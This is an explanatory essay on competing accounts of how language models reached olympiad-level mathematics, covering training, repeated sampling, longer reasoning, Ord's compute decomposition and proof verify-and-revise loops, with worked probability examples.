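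OpenAI hasn't published the training mixture, so the model's success can't support a claim that mathematics played no special part in training. OpenAI staff's description of the model as "general" doesn't settle much either. A commenter in the forum discussion *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* was struck by how often they used the word, since nobody would have expected the company to build anything else.

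### Mathematical data, rewards and verifiers

The rival explanation starts from the fact that proofs are hard to grade, because recognising a good one takes mathematical skill. The Decoder reports that in June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said on a podcast that he doubted AI could yet manage IMO problems in real time. He was concerned about the proofs a model would write in training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

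OpenAI's score a month later showed that he had been too pessimistic, but he may still have been right about the obstacle. Hsu told Scientific American that being able to grade outputs that have no single right answer contributed a lot to the result. If a general model could already tell sound proofs from unsound ones, the method may carry over easily to other fields. But if OpenAI had to train a grader on marked proofs, each new field may need its own marked examples. Hsu didn't say which it was.

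The history of the models also supports this explanation. The reasoning models tested on the USAMO in March 2025 already wrote long chains of thought, and many did well on final-answer problems, but most scored under 5% on the USAMO's proofs. Google then reported its 35 points with a model that had extra training on theorem-proving data.

Other developers have built similar training into models that people use for many kinds of work. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, summarise two published recipes:

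- DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, a high-compute version of its general model, with rewards for the quality of whole proofs. The rewards followed the method of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model the company had built for mathematics.
- The fine-tuning data for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a much smaller model, add up to roughly 26.6 million examples. They include mathematics and proofs alongside code, science, conversation and the use of software tools.

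Someone using either model for ordinary work would have no reason to notice its training in proofs. A "general" model can therefore score well on olympiad problems partly because of specialised training that its label doesn't indicate.

But training models on mathematics doesn't show that the training caused the results. Nearly every leading developer does it, so we have few examples of models failing without it. The same developers were also increasing inference compute. And if any mathematics in the training data counted as support for this explanation, no result could contradict it. A useful version has to name a specific part of the training, such as rewards for complete proofs, and predict how much worse a model would do without it.

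OpenAI's result is also limited as evidence for general methods. Wei chose mathematics as a good proving ground because, he said, people can agree on whether a proof is correct, while readers of poetry disagree much more. A training method that depends on that agreement may work less well in fields without it.

### Ability already present after pretraining

Pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics. Perhaps a model learns from this data most of the skills that olympiad problems require, and later training only makes it use them more reliably.

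The difference is easy to miss when a model is tested only once on each problem. Suppose a model writes a correct proof in 1 of every 100 attempts. In 256 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning then raised the success rate of a single attempt from 1% to 60%, someone who checked one attempt before training and one after would think the model had learned to solve the problem, even though they would probably have found a correct proof among 256 attempts before training.

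Greg Burnham, an analyst at Epoch AI, interpreted the 2025 scores in roughly this way. He had thought since the spring that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had much of the "raw material" for many USAMO problems, so he described Deep Think's later USAMO and IMO scores as "latent potential" being realised. He also thought ordinary test-time scaling accounted for much of the gap between public models and a gold-medal score.

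Huang and Yang's unverified result with Gemini 2.5 Pro, obtained without further training, supports a similar conclusion. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that strong models already contain significant mathematical capability. On this account, judging a model by one answer, or even by the best of many, can greatly underestimate what it can do when it checks and revises its work.

However, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were finished reasoning models, so their hidden ability could have come from reinforcement learning on mathematics as easily as from pretraining. To attribute that ability to pretraining, researchers have to test a base model, the checkpoint before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even a base model may have had some mathematics-specific training if its developers added mathematics in mid-training.

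The claim also needs a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited sampling it would eventually write any proof. It is reasonable to say a model "already had" an ability only if it produces a correct proof within a realistic number of attempts. A person or program must also pick that proof out from the failures. Burnham thought language models were decent judges of competition proofs, which makes the idea more practical, but a judge that often accepted bad proofs would remove most of the benefit.

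He also gave an example where sampling had not helped. In August 2025, no public model could yet solve his favourite IMO problem, which he thought required something like creativity. The public version of Deep Think got it wrong all six times he tried it. Six failures can't rule out a success rate of a few per cent, but they are a reason not to assume that every ability a model fails to show is present but hidden.

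### A broad model specialised afterwards

Li and colleagues, most of them at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, take what they call a "specializable-generalist view". They argue that developers should first make a broadly capable model and then specialise it in proofs while preserving its other abilities. They followed this plan to make SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model that scored 35 points on the IMO 2025 problems when run with a verify-and-revise loop.

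Li and colleagues' main argument is that fine-tuning a finished reasoning model is efficient. The model can already follow instructions, solve problems and use scientific knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to change how it reasons, by teaching it to search for proofs, check them and repair the gaps. They found this more efficient than teaching a base model the same habits.

The researchers warn that new training can damage the model's existing abilities. They say performance can fall substantially if the examples are too narrow or fine-tuning stops too early, even as the model begins to imitate the longer style of reasoning. They therefore mixed science, programming and ordinary chat requests into the fine-tuning data.

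In this view, inference-time compute is important because a single attempt may use up its budget finding a promising idea and leave nothing for completing the proof. Several rounds of drafting and repair can help, but only if the model stays coherent across its own drafts and criticisms. Li and colleagues credit their training for that coherence. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether training or computation mattered more, because the training determined what the computation could achieve.

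SU-01 is a less pure example of the plan than its description suggests. Its starting model, P1-30B-A3B, already scored above the gold cutoff on the problems of the 2024 International Physics Olympiad. Because it was already good at science contests, it needed less improvement than an ordinary chat model would have.

SU-01 also relied on mathematical training that others had done. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale wrote the example solutions for fine-tuning, and DeepSeekMath-V2 judged the proofs in the second stage of reinforcement learning. SU-01's own reinforcement learning lasted only 200 steps, but that figure excludes the training of those two models. The recipe shows that specialisation can take little additional training once strong mathematical models exist, but it is weaker evidence about what the first such model required.

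The evidence better supports the claim that SU-01 kept its broad abilities than the claim that its new skills spread to other sciences. Li and colleagues point out that SU-01 did well in chemistry even though reinforcement learning covered only mathematics and physics. However, the earlier fine-tuning had included general science problems, and SU-01 scored higher than the starting model in chemistry but slightly lower in biology.

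### Sceptical readings of the 2025 result

Some critics thought people were drawing conclusions from the 2025 scores far too quickly. Gary Marcus (2025), writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, accepted that the scores were very impressive. But neither company had explained why its system worked so much better than earlier ones, and Marcus and Davis saw little reason "to take on faith" that unknown techniques would work on other kinds of problem.

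The style of OpenAI's proofs also made Marcus and Davis doubt that its system was a standard language model, and therefore that people could use it as widely as one. On Problem 2, a geometry problem, Google's system gave the sort of classical argument that the problem's setters probably intended, while OpenAI's gave more than 300 lines of algebra. The prose in OpenAI's proofs was also clipped and full of reassuring asides.

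The point about style has reasonable replies. Wei called the writing "a little atrocious" and said his small team hadn't put much effort into readability. Burnham thought the text resembled a raw chain of thought and that its logic was perfectly human. The IOI result, a few weeks after the essay, showed that the model could do something besides olympiad mathematics. These replies leave open the questions about training, which don't depend on how well the proofs were written.

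Tao raised a different problem in posts on Mastodon. He asked readers to imagine human teams competing in the IMO under different conditions. The students might get several days for each problem, work together, or use a computer. Their team leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, suggest promising approaches, or submit only the best of six solutions. A team that did badly could withdraw without telling anyone. Students who might not reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these conditions. Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between them and students, without a controlled test that the companies hadn't designed themselves. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method hadn't been disclosed in advance.

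The mathematician Emily Riehl made a related objection in Scientific American. Models often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge best, and she expected human scores to improve too if contestants could do the same. The blogger sragavan99 (2025) wrote in *IMO 2025* that the exam's content changes so much from year to year that a fair comparison with the previous year's systems is essentially impossible.

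Outside the exam hall, a company is free to run a hundred copies of a model, and a score that depends on parallel attempts is still a real achievement to someone who wants to know what AI can do. This is a good answer to the complaint about fairness to students, but it doesn't explain the score. Most of Tao's altered conditions amount to more computation, better selection or outside help, and a reader who doesn't know which of them applied can't tell how much of the result to credit to the model's training.

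Later results have more fully addressed the doubt about whether AI models could do research mathematics. Marcus and Davis had called it pure fantasy to expect world-class AI mathematicians within a year, and Riehl had stressed how far olympiad problems are from research. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI models. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because they were unlikely to appear in training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. This makes it hard to argue that progress is limited to contest problems, but it doesn't show the progress outside mathematics that OpenAI's researchers had predicted.

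### What the views disagree about

The four explanations lead to different expectations about two experiments, and to different accounts of where the ability comes from.

| Explanation | More inference compute, same weights | More mathematical training, same search | Main source of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reinforcement learning and longer thinking | Large gains in many fields | Modest gains over equally good general training | Reinforcement learning methods that work across tasks |
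| Mathematical training | Limited gains unless the model has learned to judge proofs | Large gains, mostly in mathematics | Mathematical data, rewards and verifiers |
| Ability from pretraining | Large gains if good attempts can be identified | More reliable answers, few newly solvable problems | Pretraining |
| Late specialisation | Gains that depend on earlier proof training | Large gains from a short period of training | Broad training followed by proof training |

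The effect of extra computation is the easiest to measure, and where the gains stop is important. If a model keeps solving harder problems as its compute budget grows, inference compute can do much of what the OpenAI team hoped, but if its performance soon levels off, something in its training sets the limit.

The effect of mathematical training is harder to isolate. Unless the general and specialised models started from the same checkpoint and used the same search, the specialist may score higher because it had a better starting point or more attempts.

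The source of the ability is the hardest to establish because each stage of training builds on the last. Researchers can test base models to find which problems they could solve before reinforcement learning. They can then check whether later training lets the models solve more problems, or only reduces the number of attempts they need on problems they could already solve.

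## Longer reasoning and more attempts

The two simplest ways to use more inference compute without changing a model's weights are letting the model write a longer chain of thought and selecting one of many separate attempts.

### What many attempts can achieve

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same problem come out differently. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt is correct. Then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

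pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers estimate pass@*k* from a sample. If *m* of *N* attempts were correct, the obvious shortcut is to put *m*/*N* into the formula, but the result is too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use an unbiased estimator instead (the first author is Bradley Brown, not OpenAI's Noam Brown):

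pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *N*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If one of four attempts was correct, three of the six possible pairs don't include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%, compared with 44% from the shortcut.

Researchers usually report a success rate averaged over many problems, which can hide large differences between problems. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 4% chance of solving any problem in half of a test and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average success rate is 2%, but its pass@100 is only 49%, because more attempts don't help on problems it has no chance of solving.

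Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling by having two of Meta's Llama 3 models make 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems with short final answers. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, found the correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts and to 98.4% within 10,000. Across several tests, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once by a roughly constant number of percentage points over a wide range. They fitted most of the curves with the formula log *c* ≈ *ak*^*b*, where *c* is that share, *k* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model and test.

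However, these figures overstate what the models can do, since a final answer can be guessed. A program that picks at random from the 1,000 permitted answers to an AIME question has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a more than 99.9% chance in 10,000. MATH answers take more varied forms, but many are small numbers, which can also be guessed. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, answered 0.27% of the MATH problems correctly with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

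Brown and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from correct reasoning. They read 105 chains of thought in which the 8-billion-parameter model had reached a correct answer, and more than 90% were valid. Because these were solutions to grade-school word problems, the result is weak evidence about competition mathematics or weaker models.

Programs and proofs can't be guessed as easily, and the effect of training is easier to see on programming problems. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. All eight Pythia models solved none. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia's training data contained less code. If they are right, training determined whether *p* was above zero, and more attempts could help only if it was.

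### Choosing one of the attempts

Pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct, but identifying the correct attempt requires an answer key. During a contest, the system has to choose an attempt without one.

Majority voting chooses the most common final answer. It works well when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most attempts fail. For example, if 30% of attempts are correct and no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, then in 64 attempts the correct answer gets about 19 votes and each wrong answer gets at most about 6.

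With *p* = 0.02, voting usually fails. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 10% of the time. In 100 attempts, that answer gets about ten votes and the correct answer about two. In 10,000 attempts, the counts are about 1,000 and 200. More attempts therefore make voting more certain to select the wrong answer, even though they also produce more correct solutions.

In the Llama experiment, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain in accuracy from any practical selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues tried voting, choosing the answer rated highest by a reward model trained to score answers, and voting weighted by those ratings. All three methods stopped improving at around 100 attempts. The other 9,900 attempts produced many correct solutions that these methods failed to select.

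OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gives results for voting on that year's AIME:

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's general chat model at the time, and o1-preview was an early version of o1. Voting over 64 attempts instead of using a single answer raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four percentage points. With one answer per problem, o1 scored 61 points higher than GPT-4o did with voting. OpenAI doesn't give token counts, so we can't compare the total computation, but these scores make it very unlikely that voting alone could have made GPT-4o an AIME expert.

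OpenAI raised o1's score to 93% by generating 1,000 solutions and ranking them with a learned scoring function. That was almost 14 of the 15 questions, compared with about 11 for a single attempt. The extra attempts use inference compute, but the scoring function was trained, and OpenAI doesn't describe the training data. The 93% therefore doesn't measure the effect of inference compute alone.

Voting among attempts does not help choose a proof. When the problem states the result to be proved, every attempt ends with that result, including attempts with gaps. Correct proofs may also differ in both method and wording, so votes cannot be counted by matching proofs. When a problem also asks for a number or a set of functions, voting can help choose the answer, but an attempt with the right answer can still have a flawed proof.

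Selecting a proof therefore takes a judge. Suppose a judge accepts every correct proof and mistakenly accepts a fraction *f* of the incorrect ones. With many attempts, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.05, only 29% of accepted proofs are correct, however many attempts the model makes. If training raises *p* to 0.5, 95% of the proofs accepted by the same judge are correct. Real systems do better than choosing at random among accepted proofs because they compare them, as in MathArena's knockout tournament. The calculation still shows why training and sampling reinforce each other, because better training produces more correct attempts and makes them easier to find.

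### How a longer chain of thought helps

A model can't erase a token, but everything it has written influences what comes next. If it writes that a formula fails for *n* = 3, it becomes more likely to try a different approach next. It backtracks by writing that there is a problem, returning to an earlier point and continuing from there. It also checks its work in writing, for example by substituting an answer into the original equation.

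Models differ in how well they use extra tokens, in large part because of their training. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning taught o1 to recognise and correct its mistakes, divide difficult steps into easier ones and change its approach when it got stuck. These habits make extra tokens useful, and a model without them may instead repeat itself.

The o1 announcement included two charts that did much to popularise inference-time compute. The first plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, with one answer per problem, against reinforcement learning compute, and the second plots it against test-time compute. Accuracy rises steadily in both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, so readers can see the ratio between two amounts of compute but not the amounts themselves.

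In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimated the slopes from the charts. About 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. At the reinforcement learning rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would need 10,000 times as much training. He found a similar slope in a chart OpenAI showed when it launched o3, its next reasoning model.

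Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force sampling also produces nearly straight lines on such a chart, so the shape alone can't show that o1's reasoning was better than making more attempts. The essay's guess is that o1's reasoning was better. One reason to agree is that the o1 chart scores a single answer, whereas the brute-force curves count a problem as solved if any attempt is right.

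### Setting and forcing a token budget

The simplest way to control the length of a model's reasoning is to set a token limit. When the model reaches the limit, the program either stops it and marks the attempt as failed, or inserts the marker that ends the thinking and asks for an answer. Many commercial models also have effort settings that make long reasoning more or less likely. A model may use far fewer tokens than its limit, such as 2,000 out of an allowed 64,000 on an easy problem.

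*s1* (2025) introduced budget forcing, a way to control how long a model reasons. The paper tested it on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, after fine-tuning the model on just 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. Budget forcing shortened the reasoning by ending it at a limit, and lengthened it by preventing the model from finishing and appending the word "Wait". This addition often led the model to recheck its work and correct an error.

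The method raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. This is the most direct kind of evidence that inference compute helps, because the weights and questions stayed the same and only the length of the reasoning changed. The gain is small, about two more of the 30 questions on the two 2024 AIME papers.

The gains also soon leveled off. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, notes that accuracy eventually flattens and that the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, limits how long the reasoning can be. It suggests varying the inserted word or making the sampling more random to keep the model out of repetitive loops.

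*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most, if not all, of the rise in s1's curve came from cutting the reasoning short. A model stopped after a few hundred tokens does badly, and its score recovers as the limit approaches its normal length. This makes the curve steep, but the model never exceeds its usual performance. Forcing it to reason past its normal length had inconsistent effects, with accuracy rising at the fourth added "Wait" and falling at the fifth.

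Charts of accuracy against tokens, including those for o1, therefore need careful reading, because part of the slope may come from models losing accuracy when they are forced to stop early. A curve shows that extra computation adds ability only if it keeps rising past the length at which the model would have stopped on its own.

A more recent experiment shows that training can remove most of the benefit of extra length. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, after reinforcement learning with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. When the model finished, the researchers discarded its final answer, removed the end-of-thinking marker, added "Wait" and let it continue. They did this up to four times per problem, with limits of up to 64,000 tokens. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens on average, but raising the limit above 16,000 tokens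 did not improve its accuracy. The same was true on a science test, while accuracy on a programming test stopped improving by 32,000 tokens.

The model kept stopping soon after each prompt to continue, so the average extension was short, and the experiment doesn't show what the model could do with tens of thousands of additional tokens. But the early stopping is evidence that reinforcement learning had made the model good at finishing within a small token budget, and a larger budget no longer helped much.

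A model that reasons for longer can also run out of tokens before it answers, as Claude Opus 5 did on one of its IMO solutions.

### One long chain or several short ones

A developer with a fixed number of tokens has to divide them between longer reasoning and more attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, two independent attempts with a perfect way to choose between them succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*². Doubling the length of a single attempt is better if it raises the success rate above that. When *p* is small, the longer attempt has to roughly double the success rate.

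In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) investigated this before o1 was released. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 MATH problems, and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. They then compared independent attempts with two more elaborate methods.

In the first, a process reward model scored each step of a solution, and the search extended only the most promising partial solutions. With a small budget, this worked better than choosing among complete solutions. But on the easier problems, more search lowered accuracy because it found solutions that the reward model overrated. Some ended in pointless repetition, and others were only one or two steps long.

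In the second method, the model revised its own answers in sequence. On easy problems, using the whole compute budget for revisions worked best, probably because the first attempt was already close. On harder problems, a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best, since a new attempt can try a different idea. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so Snell and colleagues had to select the best answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last one.

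Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty matched or beat ordinary selection among independent attempts while using as little as a quarter of the compute. For instance, 64 attempts with revisions could do better than 256 without them. These figures exclude the 2,048 attempts used to estimate each problem's difficulty, so a practical system would achieve this saving only if it could judge difficulty with much less compute.

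Snell and colleagues also asked whether inference compute could replace a larger model. They compared the small model with one about 14 times its size, using the same total computation for pretraining and inference. Training costs about 6 operations per parameter per token, and inference about 2. If the larger model is *M* times the size, the smaller one can therefore spend

*M* + 3(*M* − 1) × (pretraining tokens / inference tokens)

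times its normal inference compute. With *M* = 14 and 0.16 inference tokens for every pretraining token, the multiplier is about 258. For a heavily used model, with 22 inference tokens per pretraining token, it is only about 16, because the saving on training is small compared with the cost of answering.

The small model outperformed the larger one on easy and medium problems, and on some hard ones if it had relatively few questions to answer. On the hardest problems, more inference compute helped very little and the larger model did better. IMO problems were that hard for nearly every model of 2024, so these results gave little reason to expect that longer computation alone would solve one.

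The experiment's gains from computation also depended on mathematical training. Prompting alone had not made models good at revising or checking mathematical work, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 for both tasks. They expected future models to learn these skills in their general training. If that has happened, a developer can now run such methods without a separate mathematical fine-tuning step, but the model will still have learned the skills through training.

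Long chains are also slower in a timed contest, because a model has to write them one token after another, while separate attempts can run on different processors at once. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting, using an updated version of the s1 model on MATH problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but voting could reach that accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. This helps explain why an entry to the IMO might use hundreds of processors even if a single long chain would use fewer tokens.

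### Ord's estimate of what the extra tokens contributed

All these experiments start with a trained model and add computation. It is harder to determine how much of the improvement from chat models to reasoning models came from the additional tokens. In the best-known estimate, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that most of it did.

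He built on the data in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. By that measure, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement.

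Epoch AI measured the effect of training by comparing the old model with the new one with extended thinking turned off. Ord pointed out that the new model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old one, so some of the improvement attributed to training came from more computation.

To correct for this, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at several settings against its average number of output tokens, with the tokens on a logarithmic axis, and drew a line through the points. He then read off the line's value at the number of tokens the older model used. The gap between that value and the older model's score is the benefit of training when both models use the same number of tokens. He attributed the rest of the improvement, along the line to the longest setting, to inference compute.

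| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

OTIS Mock AIME is a practice contest in the style of the AIME. The two mathematics tests have the largest shares from additional tokens, which at first seems to strongly support the inference-time explanation.

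Some of the method's assumptions hold up reasonably well. A straight line can't be right everywhere, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, but Ord also tried S-shaped curves and the gain at equal length was still clearly the smaller part. He also had to assume that the older model was the starting point for the newer one, which Epoch AI compared to reading tea leaves. Ord replied that if Anthropic had made other improvements in between, removing them would make the effect of reinforcement learning even smaller. That is true of improvements that raise the score at equal length, but if they also made the newer model better at using long chains of reasoning, part of the gain he credits to inference would belong to training.

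The larger difficulty is the order of the calculation. Write *S*(*T*, *C*) for the score with training *T* and inference compute *C*, and use 0 for the old level and 1 for the new. Ord splits the improvement like this:

[*S*(*T*₁, *C*₀) − *S*(*T*₀, *C*₀)] + [*S*(*T*₁, *C*₁) − *S*(*T*₁, *C*₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from training at the old reasoning length, and the second is the gain from extra length with the new model. Adding compute first and training second would be just as valid and could give a very different answer. In the earlier invented example, the score is 4 points at first, 8 with more compute alone, 12 with more training alone, and 35 with both. Ord's order attributes 8 points to training and 23 to compute, while the reverse order attributes 27 to training and 4 to compute.

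Testing the reverse order on the real models would require measuring *S*(*T*₀, *C*₁), the older model's score with about 30 times as many tokens. Ord's data don't include that measurement, and the older model doesn't naturally write such long chains. The closest evidence in the o1 announcement suggests that the gain might be small, since 64 votes added only four points to GPT-4o's AIME score. But GPT-4o is a different model, and voting uses computation differently, so this result can't establish the size of the effect.

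Ord acknowledges that reinforcement learning taught the model to make productive use of chains up to 30 times as long. He treats the resulting gain as inference-scaling because users pay for those tokens with every question. This is a convincing account of costs, but as an explanation of the improvement, it attributes the gains to inference compute alone, when they also required the training.

The data cover only one pair of models from one company, and all three tests ask for short answers. Epoch AI warned that the models might have seen some of the problems in training. Nobody has published a similar calculation for proofs, where models have to keep a long argument free of errors.

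### The same score with fewer tokens

Ord's decomposition covers the step from a chat model to the first reasoning models. Comparing later generations better shows whether progress has continued to depend on longer answers.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes that comparison on FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell by about two thirds. Ord's follow-up reports a change in the same direction, with o3 needing about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on a science test and a programming test.

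Since the score is fixed, longer reasoning can't explain this improvement. Mathematical training, a larger network or better training in general could have made each token more useful in the newer models, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these causes. Epoch AI adds that benchmark results may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

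Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when extra computation at inference time can solve a problem, it is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning. It also accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it doubts his figure of 10,000, which depends on a few points on a chart without numbers. Better algorithms can also change how steeply performance improves. In one study of reinforcement learning, performance rose more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with a standard one, although at much smaller scales than OpenAI's.

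Longer outputs can also reflect larger tasks. A model uses more tokens to write a whole program than a single function, and a person would write more too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring the cost of computation as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. By that standard, most progress in 2025 probably didn't come from inference scaling, according to the essay. It treats the IMO as an exception, where some of the key advances likely came from using much more computation relative to human effort. This is an informed guess, and the essay's charts use made-up data, but olympiad problems stay about the same size from year to year, so larger tasks can't explain the increase in computation there.

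The 2026 IMO results suggest that the newest models need less of this extra effort. If each of Claude Opus 5's 24 accepted solutions had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be at least 88% for all 24 to succeed even 5% of the time. Even if the graders missed a few errors, making a hundred attempts and choosing between them would add almost nothing. Anthropic hasn't published the model's IMO scores with smaller token limits, which would show how much its success depends on long reasoning.

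## Checking and revising proofs

If a proof has the right idea but leaves out one case, a method that selects among finished attempts can only reject it and rely on another attempt being complete. A verify-and-revise loop can use more tokens to fill in the missing case.

### The loop step by step

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop in which one model does all the work under different prompts:

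1. **Draft.** The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and tells the model to present only what it can prove if it can't finish.
2. **Self-improve.** The model reviews its draft and tries to make it better.
3. **Criticise.** Under a verifier prompt, the model goes through the proof step by step and writes a bug report. It must not repair anything.
4. **Review the report.** In this optional step, the model deletes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
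5. **Rewrite.** The model corrects the proof using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. **Decide.** The program accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times out of five. It rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after many rounds.

The second step exists because of a token limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro could think for at most 32,768 tokens per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft, since proving even a trivial fact might take a few thousand. A second request lets the model think for up to another 32,768 tokens. Huang and Yang found that the first drafts were poor and that this step noticeably improved them.

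The verifier classifies each fault as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error, such as deducing *A* − *C* > *B* − *D* from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D*, breaks the argument. The verifier then ignores whatever depends on that step but still checks any independent cases. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument. The verifier records the gap, assumes the step is true and continues checking, so one report can cover faults throughout the proof.

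Each round begins with the current proof and its bug report. The verifier's prompt contains only the problem and the proof, not the reasoning that produced the proof. Because a whole run can fail, Huang and Yang ran the procedure several times, starting from a new draft each time.

Larger systems keep a pool of proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives the settings for a loop that DeepSeek designed for DeepSeekMath-V2, which has a specially trained verifier. The loop starts with 128 proofs, checks each one 64 times and keeps the best 32. The model then rewrites each of these, given eight critiques of it, harshest first. The loop stops after eight rounds, or earlier if a proof's average score reaches 0.99999. The first round alone takes 8,192 checks, so the system checks proofs far more often than it writes them.

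Some successful systems send no criticism back to the model that writes the proofs. Moshkov and colleagues mention Nomos, which achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam by generating proofs in parallel, scoring them and consolidating the results.

### What repeated checks can establish

Suppose 5% of a model's draft proofs are correct, and a verifier accepts 80% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. In one check, the verifier accepts 40 of the correct proofs and 190 of the wrong ones, so only 40 of the 230 accepted proofs, or 17%, are correct.

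If each check is independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a proof is correct after it passes *n* of them:

correct : wrong = (0.05 × 0.8^*n*) : (0.95 × 0.2^*n*) = 4^*n* : 19

Each pass multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by four. After five passes the odds are 1,024 to 19, so 98% of the accepted proofs are correct. But a correct proof has only a 33% chance of passing all five checks, and the model has to write about 60 drafts for each one that passes.

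The checks may not be independent, though. A model that overlooks an error once may overlook it every time. Suppose one wrong proof in ten contains an error that the verifier can't see, so it accepts those proofs as often as correct ones. To keep its overall error rate at 20%, it must accept about 13% of the other wrong proofs. The first check gives the same result as before, but further checks help much less:

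| Checks passed | Correct share, independent checks | Correct share, shared blind spot | Correct proofs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 46% | 30% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 51% |
| 5 | 98% | 34% | 33% |

With the blind spot, the share cannot exceed 34.5%, because the 1,000 drafts include 50 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones that this verifier cannot distinguish from them, however many times it checks. A verifier with different weaknesses could distinguish them, and better drafts would also help.

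These figures are for fixed drafts, whereas in a revision loop the model changes the proof between checks. Rewriting can correct a wrong proof, but the model stops once the verifier reports no errors, which can also happen when a rewrite only makes an error harder to detect.

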